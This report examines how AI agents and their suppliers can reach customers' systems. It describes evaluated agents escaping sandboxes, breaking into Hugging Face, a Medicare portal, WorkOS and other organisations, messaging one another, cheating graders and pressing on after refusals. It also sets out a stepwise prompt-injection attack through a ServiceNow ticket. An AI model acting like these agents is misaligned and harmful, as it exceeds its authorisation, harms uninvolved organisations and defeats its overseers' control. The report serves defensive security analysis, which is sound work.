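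One of the organisations is an IT services firm in Noida, near Delhi, that had done backend work for an American company. AI agents were using information the American company had supplied for research and evaluation. They went beyond the restrictions on their task, reached systems linked to the Noida firm and gained access to sensitive information there.

In this case, a customer's information put the supplier at risk, whereas a supplier's agent usually endangers the supplier's customers. The newspaper mentions no agreement between the Noida firm and whoever ran the agents, and the firm did not detect the agents.

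The official's account leaves out how the American company's information led the agents to the Noida firm. The information may have included a working credential for the firm's systems, which would fit CERT-In's general description of the cases and would mean that the American company had exposed its own supplier. Or it may have contained only names and addresses, and the agents then found a weakness that the Noida firm had left open. It is unclear whether the agents could also see data belonging to the firm's other clients. IT services firms usually work for many clients at once, so access to the firm's systems may well have given the agents access to its clients' systems.

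The booking supplier could cause the same kind of accident without running an agent itself. Suppose it pays a contractor to maintain its reporting tools, and the contractor does similar work for nine other software companies. The supplier gives an AI company a copy of its code to test how well an agent can find faults in it. A settings file in the copy contains the address and password of the contractor's server. While trying to reproduce a fault, the agent logs in to that server and reads files belonging to the nine other companies.

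The supplier was entitled to share its own code, but not to let anyone into the contractor's server. CERT-In now advises AI developers to use made-up credentials in evaluations, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. In this example, a made-up password would have kept the agent out of the contractor's server.

The Indian Express describes a second case, in which another company had stored important passwords in plain text, so the agents could read them. Financial Express adds that agents under evaluation reused exposed credentials across different operations, so one leaked password could lead to more than one intrusion.

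None of the affected Indian organisations had detected the access. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* says only that most were unaware of it, but NDTV and The Indian Express report that the AI companies raised the alarm in every disclosed case. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis explained to Business Standard that an intruder with a valid credential sets off no security alarms.

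The official called the damage relatively limited, because the AI companies had found the activity in their own reviews and warned the government in time. This assessment is preliminary and probably depends heavily on the AI companies' records. Organisations that did not notice the activity at the time would find it hard to dispute those records.

### A research task in Australia

In the Australian case, OpenAI's researchers were evaluating an internal model and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. The agent had no instructions to test anyone's security. It ran without the safeguards OpenAI normally puts on its public products. OpenAI seems to have assumed that an agent looking for health statistics would stop where a website refused it access.

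Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent got the portal's server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

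OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal held non-sensitive information. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent may also have affected three other public bodies, including the institute that had first refused it, but nobody had confirmed this.

How the agent responded to being refused mattered more than the data. A human researcher who cannot get a dataset usually asks for it or does without. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that many models turn to a more powerful tool after an ordinary error, and this agent seems to have treated a refusal like such an error.

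OpenAI was slow to find and report the breach. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, about 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past runs. The company emailed Services Australia four weeks later, on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the message went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. The agency's security team opened it about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

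Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI for the delay. But he also wanted the investigation to find out why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### Hacking exercises that reached real companies

In the other well-documented cases, the agents were told to break into something, but only inside an exercise. The best known is the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each task required an agent to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents worked in a sandbox whose only internet access was supposed to be through a service for installing software packages.

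OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. They also used the service to leave one another messages, although most were supposed to work alone. Some agents that were stuck on their tasks guessed that Hugging Face might have solutions, and from 11 July they broke in using exposed credentials and further unknown flaws.

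The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took complete control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for internal services, and copied part of the private data into a public dataset. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had accessed was the ExploitGym solutions, in five datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

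Besides entering Hugging Face, the agents took over an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and used it as a base. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data.

The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already worked out the right flag by cheating. They had read a public description of the test and believed the grader would also check how they had found the flag, but the grader in OpenAI's version did not. Many of their tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A supplier's agent can easily get an impossible task too, for example if the booking agent has to repair a record that the database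 will not let it change.

Anthropic's cases came from similar exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave it access anyway, so the only boundary was a false statement in the prompt. Irregular made the same kind of mistake in exercises for OpenAI, whose models also reached the public internet.

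Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases. In one, the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company's systems in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

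The third case is the malicious package mentioned earlier, which Claude Mythos 5 published to trick a company that existed only in the exercise. The package ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them. It sent that company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems. Claude had not known that the security company existed when it published the package.

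Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack, so it could not finish its task. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model tried to quit eight times but had no way to. It then found a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation, used a password it found there to gain administrator access, and viewed one person's personal information.

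The WorkOS case shows that smaller operators can lose control of an agent too. WorkOS is itself a supplier, selling a platform for software developers. An outside researcher was running benchmark tests with ARTEX, an AI tool that attempts break-ins largely by itself. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the agent escaped its isolated environment and reached WorkOS unintentionally. How it escaped is not public.

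The agent, which a researcher was running as an experiment, entered an internal sales application at WorkOS. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that the data it took included customers' names, phone numbers and email addresses, as well as parts of sales and support conversations. These customers had never dealt with the researcher, who says the data has been deleted and was not shared with anyone else. WorkOS accepted much of the blame. Menow's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* reports that the company found the application was open to the internet, accepted a guessable credential left over from development, and did not limit how many requests a user could make.

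### Who noticed

| Organisation entered | First known entry | First to notice | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic | August | Anthropic |
| Three companies in Anthropic's July report | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | Anthropic |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | Information Age |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July | Hugging Face |
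| WorkOS | 25 October | A WorkOS employee | 30 October | Origo |
| Indian organisations | Not public | The AI companies | Not public | ETV Bharat |

The intrusions at Hugging Face and WorkOS were both fairly conspicuous. Hugging Face's records of the attack contain more than 17,000 events, and the WorkOS employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system, though only after the agent had finished downloading the data. An agent that logs in with a working password and reads a few records is much harder to spot.

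OpenAI detected its agent's intrusion into Hugging Face later than Hugging Face did. OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but its later timeline dates the alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, cite two people who say that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after that announcement. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that a team at OpenAI saw models reaching the internet in late May, and that the company now says such signals could have led it to act sooner.

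Ax Sharma of Manifold Security argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that if a leading AI company cannot see what its own agent is doing in real time, other companies should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. This is sensible advice, but OpenAI's failure at Hugging Face does not show that most companies are unable to monitor their agents. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not applied it to the tests involved. The company estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

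Late discovery also makes it harder to establish what happened. If an organisation deletes its logs after 30 days and is warned after 84 days, it has no logs from the incident to check and has to rely on the account of the agent's operator. India requires organisations to report an incident within six hours, but the six hours start only when they notice it.

### Weak access controls or bad conduct?

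One explanation for these cases is that access controls failed. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos says the Hugging Face break-in is more about containment than about the attacker, and that long-established security basics still determine the outcome. CERT-In also stresses that the weaknesses in the Indian cases were old ones. In July, Anthropic similarly described its first three cases as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model.

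Weak security explains how the agents got in and which organisations they harmed. In Anthropic's cases, Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. WorkOS would probably have been safe if its sales application had not been open to the internet. Anthropic later changed its mind about the models, but it still believed that none of its cases would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet.

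Open routes don't explain why an agent uses them. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed sandbox. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. Agents with much the same access also behaved differently from one another. Some of OpenAI's agents read the messages about Hugging Face and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

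In September Anthropic withdrew its earlier judgement and blamed the models' conduct as well. It said they had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and "recklessness", trying to finish their task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. With clearer signs that it was on the real internet, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original incident, Opus 4.7 had known that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of which systems were in scope might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but probably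 not the Mythos 5 one.

The research model stopped, but that looks less reassuring given that it carried on attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models behaved similarly in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do so to a real company.

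Anthropic admits that in July it relied too much on what Claude said it believed. For its September assessment, Anthropic also used experiments and measurements of the models' internal activity, but it describes those measurements as only weakly suggestive.

The two explanations are compatible, and OpenAI blames both its models' behaviour and its missing safeguards. They also interact, because rare weaknesses matter more when an agent is persistent. If any company's system will serve its purpose, the agent can keep trying systems until it gets into one, even if most companies have good security. Suppose one system in 1,000 has a weakness the agent can use. An agent that tries one system has a 0.1% chance of getting in. If it tries 9,000, and the weaknesses occur independently, its chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.999^9000, or more than 99.9%.

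The explanations also suggest different precautions for each organisation. The booking supplier can choose a model that stops when refused and limit the addresses its agent can contact, but it cannot fix an unrelated organisation's weak password. That organisation cannot control the supplier's agent and can only improve its own security.

### How often would a supplier's agent do this?

These cases don't settle that question, because nearly all of them arose in tests or research. Most of the documented agents had instructions to hack something, and the models from OpenAI and Anthropic ran without some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models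 would have blocked all three cases the company first disclosed.

Both companies assessed their own products after the event. Their findings also may not apply to a supplier that builds its own agent, since the supplier might use the same model with a different harness and prompt.

The available counts don't give a usable rate for such incidents. Anthropic's first review found six runs that harmed real organisations among 141,006 in which Claude might have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. But many of those runs may have had no open connection, and hacking exercises are a poor guide to how an agent would behave when repairing bookings. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious as the four already known. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting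 Over 100 Organisations* says OpenAI's review will take months.

Some evidence comes from more ordinary work. The Australian agent was only looking up health spending, although it too lacked the usual safeguards. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, both in evaluations and while Anthropic staff were using it. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In most cases, though, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and a booking agent that fixes records all day will also meet restrictions.

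## What happens when someone else takes over the agent or its credentials?

An attacker can gain an agent's authority by stealing the credentials its supplier stores or by steering the agent through prompt injection. Token theft has already harmed many companies, including customers of three suppliers in 2025 and 2026.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and turn them into sales leads. Its owner, Salesloft, says it has more than 5,000 customers. Drift stored OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts. Customers could also connect Salesloft to hundreds of other services, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft Azure (Krebs on Security, 2025).

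The break-in began in Salesloft's GitHub account. Google's Mandiant found that an intruder had access to it from March to June 2025, according to The Record. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud servers and copied customers' tokens. A Google analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI agent* said a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The intruder used a program to repeat the theft at one organisation after another.

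Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. They believe the intruder mainly wanted credentials, because the intruder searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems.

Cloudflare (2025), which used Drift on its own website, published a timeline of the attack. The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce tenant on 12 August. Over the next few days they studied how Cloudflare handled support cases, counted the cases and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August they copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft, so Cloudflare's staff had to reconstruct it from other logs.

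Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and the thefts stopped. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that the breach affected it, six days after its data was stolen.

Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe, and Google repeated this in its public warning of 26 August. Two days later Google corrected the warning, reporting that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. It told customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. A customer that had connected Drift only to its email therefore had no reason to act for eight days after Salesloft's first notice.

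The theft also put Cloudflare's customers at risk. Some had pasted keys into their support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them, saw no sign of misuse, and told the affected customers on 2 September. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce tenant, the intruder had tried a token belonging to a Cloudflare customer. The token was invalid, but it may have come from another Drift customer's data. If so, the intruder was using one victim's records to attack another.

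Google told CyberScoop that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, and Cloudflare also put the number of affected organisations in the hundreds. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025), while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". The 22 are probably a minimum, since a company that lost only sales contacts may never announce it.

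### Context.ai and Vercel, February to April 2026

Context.ai's AI Office Suite let people use agents to build documents and presentations, and to act in their other applications. A stolen token from this product led to the Vercel break-in. Context.ai took weeks to realise that its users' tokens had been stolen.

The breach appears to have started in about February 2026, when malware called Lumma Stealer infected a system at Context.ai, according to Trend Micro (2026). SpecterOps repeats a report that an employee had downloaded a cheat for the game Roblox. In March Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud servers. It hired investigators, informed one customer and shut the product down. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the company learned only on 19 April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens too.

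Shutting down the product did not make those tokens safe, because a stolen copy can keep working without the supplier's servers until it expires or someone revokes it.

One Vercel employee's token was enough to give an intruder access to customers' environment variables, the settings an application needs when it runs, which often include database passwords and keys to other services. The intruder went from the employee's Google account to their Vercel account, and then into an internal environment where the variables could be read. Vercel encrypts all of them, but it protected only those marked "sensitive" from being read back, and the intruder decrypted some that weren't.

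Vercel (2026) first identified a limited group of affected customers, then found a few more accounts when it widened its search. It closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after announcing it. Vercel also warned customers that deleting their projects or accounts would not remove the risk, because the stolen keys might still give access to their live systems. Each customer had to replace those keys at every service that accepted them.

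Vercel was hit by the compromise of Context.ai's Google connection, which it says may also have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

### Klue and Huntress, June 2026

Klue sells market intelligence to sales teams. Its Battlecards app reads customers' records in Salesforce, and customers could also connect Klue to eight other services, including Slack, Google Drive and Zoom.

In 2022 Klue gave an outside company a credential for a limited pilot. Four years later the credential still worked, although Klue had abandoned the project, and it allowed its holder to change Klue's code. NHIMG (2026), which trains companies to manage such credentials, pieced this history together from several accounts, including one from Huntress, a security company among the victims.

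On 11 June 2026 an attacker used the credential to add code to the service that runs Klue's integrations. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) says the investigators did not find out how the attacker obtained the credential. The code collected customers' access and refresh tokens, which let the attacker query their Salesforce accounts directly. NHIMG cites one account that received almost 1,000 queries in 15 minutes and another where the copying lasted more than six hours. The largest known theft involved about 13.9 million records.

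Klue says Salesforce warned it on 12 June. Cimpanu (2026), in *Klue breach impacts security firms*, reports that alerts went off at two security companies, Huntress and ReliaQuest, and that both later notified Klue. Both accounts can be true, and in each Klue needed a warning from outside.

Klue disabled the attackers' access that morning. On 13 June it sent its customers a general alert without saying whose data the attackers had taken. Three days later, Huntress staff received emails saying "Your data has been downloaded" and giving them 48 hours to respond, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). The attackers had taken business contacts, price quotes and sales messages from Huntress, which says they took no passwords or payment card information. They published Huntress's data on 22 June.

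As with Drift, the news took longer to reach the customers of Klue's customers. ControlUp, which had also connected Klue to Salesforce, emailed its own customers on 26 June, 15 days after the attack began (ControlUp, *Klue Third-Party Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

Klue has not published the number of victims. Eleven companies had confirmed by 25 June that they were affected, and *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), from the US financial industry regulator FINRA, mentions more than a dozen. An extortion group claimed 195, but it had a financial reason to exaggerate. Many of the confirmed victims sell security products, perhaps because such companies are quicker to detect a theft or more willing to admit one.

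### How the thefts compare

| | Drift | Context.ai | Klue |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier held | Tokens for customers' Salesforce accounts and many other services | Tokens that individual users had granted, some for work accounts | Tokens for up to nine services |
| How long the stolen tokens worked | At least 12 days for Salesforce, nearly three weeks for email | Unclear, but Context.ai recognised the theft at least 19 days afterwards | About a day |
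| Who cut them off | Salesloft and Salesforce, then Google | Apparently Google, which deleted the app's account | Klue, and Salesforce later blocked the app |
| How customers learned | A notice that did not mention theft, then direct warnings | From Context.ai, after Vercel had investigated | A general alert, followed for some by an extortion email |

The entry about Google deleting Context.ai's account comes from Jaime Blasco, a security specialist quoted by Help Net Security, and not from Google.

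Klue's tokens stopped working much sooner than Drift's, but the attacker still copied millions of records within a day. At three and a half minutes per customer, about as long as the Cloudflare export took, a thief with the booking supplier's tokens could copy all 200 customers' data one at a time in under twelve hours. Copying from several customers at once would be faster.

Short-lived access tokens would not necessarily have helped. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) found that the attacker used refresh tokens in some of the affected accounts. A thief can keep using a refresh token to get new access tokens, so it matters little that each one expires after an hour.

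The Klue credential that let the attackers in was at least as important as the tokens they took. It had gone unused for a long time, so nobody was likely to think of it when listing threats to customers' Salesforce data. But anyone who could change the integration service could collect every token that passed through it. A customer could have carefully reviewed its connection to Klue without learning that the credential existed.

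Salesforce was well placed to stop both thefts from its customers. It could see the same app behaving strangely in many companies' accounts, whereas each company could see only its own. It could also cut off the app everywhere at once. Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisory* (2026) on 17 June that no organisation could connect through Battlecards until further notice. This also stopped the service for customers who had lost nothing, which is reasonable when nobody yet knows which customers are affected.

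The Klue attacker was fairly easy to recognise in the logs. The requests came from new internet addresses, used different software from the real app and arrived in unusual numbers. An attacker who steers the supplier's own agent can avoid most of these signs, because the agent makes the requests from its usual address.

### Steering an agent through a support ticket

ServiceNow sells a platform that companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work. The security company AppOmni says 8,400 organisations use it. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Aaron Costello, then head of software security research at AppOmni, had used a support ticket to turn ServiceNow's agents against the organisation running them.

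Costello describes the test in an article for AppOmni. It involved two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that reads and categorises support tickets and one that can read, create and update records. Costello also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but could not read other people's. The attack then went as follows:

1. The user opened a ticket. Its description told any agent reading it to copy the contents of somebody else's ticket into this one, and to look for another agent if it could not do so itself.
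2. An administrator asked the categorising agent to process the ticket.
3. The agent treated the description as part of its task and recruited the record-management agent.
4. The second agent copied the confidential text, which the user could then read in their own ticket.

The user had no permission to see that text, but the agents were running with the permissions of the administrator who had started the task, so the ticket made them confused deputies. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send information out by email.

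In what AppOmni calls second-order prompt injection, an attacker's instructions can sit in a stored record until someone with more authority asks an agent to read it. The attacker doesn't need to talk to a powerful agent, or even have permission to use one.

By default, ServiceNow put agents deployed in the same place into one team and let them discover one another, which made it easy for them to recruit each other. Costello says users often did not realise this. The attack also required the agents' tools to run without a person approving each action, so an organisation that required approval for changes to records would have had a chance to stop it.

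ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risks of letting agents communicate, but did not change the feature. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reported in early 2026 that the feature was still on by default. ServiceNow had acted quickly on another of Costello's findings, a flaw that let an attacker impersonate someone whose email address they knew.

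ServiceNow has a reasonable case for keeping the feature, because customers buy specialised agents partly so that the agents can work together. But that doesn't justify switching it on for organisations that may not know it exists. Costello's suggestion that customers have to opt in seems better, because it would keep the feature available and make somebody at each organisation responsible for choosing it.

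The demonstration is limited evidence because Costello chose the agents and wrote the ticket, and the article gives no success rate for the attack. AppOmni also used the findings to promote a product that monitors agents. But in its reply, ServiceNow did not dispute what its agents had done, which makes the basic finding more credible.

### How planted instructions could reach a supplier's customers

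Costello's ticket moved information between users of a single organisation. The same method can work across customers if a supplier's agent reads text from one customer and has authority in both customers' systems.

Suppose an attacker enters an invalid date in a hotel's public booking form and puts instructions in the notes field, where the booking agent will read them. The instructions are to copy other hotels' guest lists into the attacker's booking. The booking software then emails the attacker a confirmation that includes the notes.

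The attacker does this without stealing a credential or logging in as anyone. The hotel has done nothing unusual, because guests need somewhere to mention a late arrival. In Costello's test, the damage depended partly on which user started the agent, so targeting an employee with few permissions would have done less harm. But the booking agent always runs under the account that covers all 200 customers, so the attacker can plant the text anywhere the agent will read it.

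Steering the agent gives an attacker less control than stealing a token. The model may not follow the instructions, or may follow them incorrectly, and the agent can use only the tools it has. The attacker also needs a way to get the results back. A thief with a token can write exact queries, read the results and try again, as the intruder at Cloudflare did for several days.

After a theft, revoking the stolen tokens shuts the thief out. If someone is steering the agent with planted text, replacing its credential achieves little, because the harness will use the new one the next time the agent requests an action. To recover, the supplier has to stop the agent, find the planted text, and check whether the agent copied that text into other records, where the agent might read it again.

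### What agents add

All three token thefts would have been possible with ordinary software. The intruder at Drift did not need the chatbot and could have taken the same Salesforce data from any sales tool that stored the same tokens. Salesloft attributed the breach to the compromise of its GitHub account, not to a weakness in Drift, according to SecurityWeek (2025). Klue's attacker also used stored tokens, not an agent.

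Agents can still make such thefts more damaging, partly because an agent becomes more useful with each system it can act in, which gives its supplier a reason to offer more connections and its users a reason to accept them. SpecterOps argues that employees are connecting AI tools to company accounts faster than security teams can review them. It gives no figures, but the Vercel case fits the description. Klue's nine integrations show that suppliers were already collecting tokens for many services without agents, so agents are probably speeding up an existing trend.

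Agents may also lead people to grant broader permissions. A program that only reads sales records needs only read permission. Context.ai's agents were supposed to carry out tasks across people's applications, which usually requires permission to change data too. A thief with read access can copy a company's data, and one who can also make changes may be able to alter records or send messages in the company's name.

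The evidence that users give AI tools broader access is weaker than the argument for it. One employee's choice of "Allow All" does not show what most users do, and Context.ai points out that Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed the grant. The Drift case shows how a narrower connection can limit what an attacker reaches. Google said the stolen email tokens could open only the accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same organisation.

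An attacker can steer an agent with ordinary sentences, such as instructions in a support ticket. The supplier can make its agent less likely to follow those instructions, but cannot stop it reading the tickets without making it useless for the job.

An attacker could also start a token theft by steering an agent. Suppose the booking supplier has a coding agent that reads customers' bug reports and can change the software that handles their integrations. A planted report might lead the agent to add code that collects tokens, as Klue's attacker did. The attacker would then have the tokens for all 200 customers without first finding a forgotten credential.

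## How can an agent's authority be cut down to its task?

Least privilege dates from 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They also wanted systems to check every attempt to access a resource, not just the first.

Most organisations settled for looser permissions, given out by role. Anyone in accounts gets every permission that accounts staff might need and keeps it all year. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, explains that the stricter approach was impractical because someone would have had to change each employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task, however, arrives as text that software can read, so a program can choose the permissions in well under a second.

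Role-based permissions are a poor fit for the booking agent because its role is to repair bookings at all 200 customers. Permissions that match this role still let one mistake reach every customer.

### Five levels of narrowing

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, describes five levels at which a supplier can narrow an agent's access. The table applies them to a hotel booking whose departure date is before its arrival date.

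| Level | What it limits | For this repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | No administration tool and no tool for restoring backups |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | The editing tool appears only after the agent has read the booking |
| Argument | What the agent can pass to the tool | One booking number, and only a new departure date |
| Data | How much comes back to the model | The dates and room, without the guest's name or notes |
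| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that checks room availability cannot edit bookings |

Hiding tools is probably the easiest of these, but according to the review, each remaining tool stays as powerful as before. An editing tool that accepts any booking number can change every booking at every customer. Limiting the arguments a tool accepts therefore matters most for a supplier.

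The limit on data keeps names and the notes field from the model, so it cannot leak those names or follow instructions planted in the notes. But the agent will misjudge some bookings that only the notes explain, such as a room that a guest has deliberately booked twice.

Narrow permissions can together reveal more than anyone intended. An agent allowed to read appointment times in one system and email addresses in another can work out who is having dental treatment, though neither system reveals this alone.

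### Issuing a credential for one repair

The goal "find and repair faulty booking records" combines two jobs. Finding faults means looking at every customer's bookings, but spotting a departure date before an arrival date doesn't take an agent. An ordinary script can run that search with read-only access and open a separate repair task for each fault. The agent then needs access to only one booking at a time, which it can get as follows:

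1. **Request.** The script opens a task for booking 2306 at one hotel. The agent's harness proves the agent's identity to a credential service and asks for access for that task. The identity by itself opens no customer's records. An agent needs some credential in order to ask for another, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends this separation so that the initial one does not become a universal key.
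2. **Policy check.** The service confirms that the task is open and that the booking belongs to the hotel, then looks up which permissions this kind of fault requires. The model has no say in them. In the system that *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests, too, reviewed settings fix the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model cannot add to them.
3. **Exchange.** The service issues a short-lived token that names the hotel, the booking, the permitted actions and the expiry time. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a service that also ties each token to the identity of the agent receiving it, so a thief cannot use it from elsewhere.
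4. **Call.** The harness sends the token and the proposed correction to a proxy, a program that stands between the agent and the database. The proxy compares the correction with the token. If they match, it makes the change using the real database password, which the agent never has.
5. **Expiry.** The token stops working after five minutes, or sooner if the task closes. The supplier can also revoke it early. In the design in *Delegation Without Trust*, revoking a token also cancels any tokens that sub-agents received through it.

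A short token lifetime alone does not restrict an agent to its task. One of the tokens in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* has an expiry time and a valid signature but no limit on actions or resources. With such a token, a fast booking agent could reach all 200 customers in well under five minutes.

The same paper reports tests of the stricter versions. Tokens tied to a private key behaved correctly in all eight test cases, which included a stolen token without its key and a replayed request. A separate policy checker handled all 21 of its cases correctly, allowing 4 requests and refusing 17. These results show that the software enforced its rules in the chosen cases, but not that the rules were the right ones, and writing the right rules is the harder part for most suppliers.

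Access also may not end exactly when it is set to expire. Parkinson and colleagues point out in their paper on elastic least privilege that systems may keep copies of a revoked token for a while, and requests already on their way will still go through.

Tools exist for storing credentials separately from agents. But according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), agent software still handles secrets without standard practices.

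### The permissions before and after

| Permission | Shared service account | Token for booking 2306 |
|---|---|---|
| Read bookings | Every booking at 200 customers | Booking 2306, without the guest's name or notes |
| Change bookings | Every field | The departure date, once |
| Delete bookings | Any | None |
| Use backups | Read and overwrite | Read yesterday's version of booking 2306 |
| Use customers' payment, email and customer-record services | At least 600 connections | None |
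| Duration | No end date | Five minutes |

With the token, an agent that misreads a date spoils only one booking. The driving-school receptionist who typed the wrong booking number could no longer delete a hotel guest's reservation, because the service would not open a task for a booking that isn't the driving school's.

The token still lets the agent enter a wrong date. Suppose the guest arrives on 10 June and should leave on 13 June, but the agent enters 30 June. The booking software might then automatically charge the guest for 17 extra nights and email a receipt, even though the agent has no access to the payment service. The supplier could have the proxy reject any correction that makes a stay longer than two weeks, and hold back charges and emails until someone has confirmed the repair.

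Narrow tokens also don't stop an agent from repeating the same mistake with a fresh token each time. Preventing that requires limits on the agent while it is running.

### Choosing permissions by task

The booking supplier can write a fixed list of permissions for each kind of fault, but a company whose agents do varied office work can't write such lists. Noyan therefore tested whether a program could choose the permissions by reading each task.

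The test used 600 tasks that a language model wrote for an invented company with six departments: engineering, data, security, customer success, finance and legal. Each task's label listed which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company. Noyan trained on 500 tasks and tested on the other 100.

Three programs were used to predict the right permissions. The first was a simple statistical model that counts words. The second was Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial language model given six examples. The third was RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model that Noyan trained for the job in about 14 minutes.

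| Program | Tasks given an unnecessary permission | Tasks refused a necessary one |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 33% | 43% |
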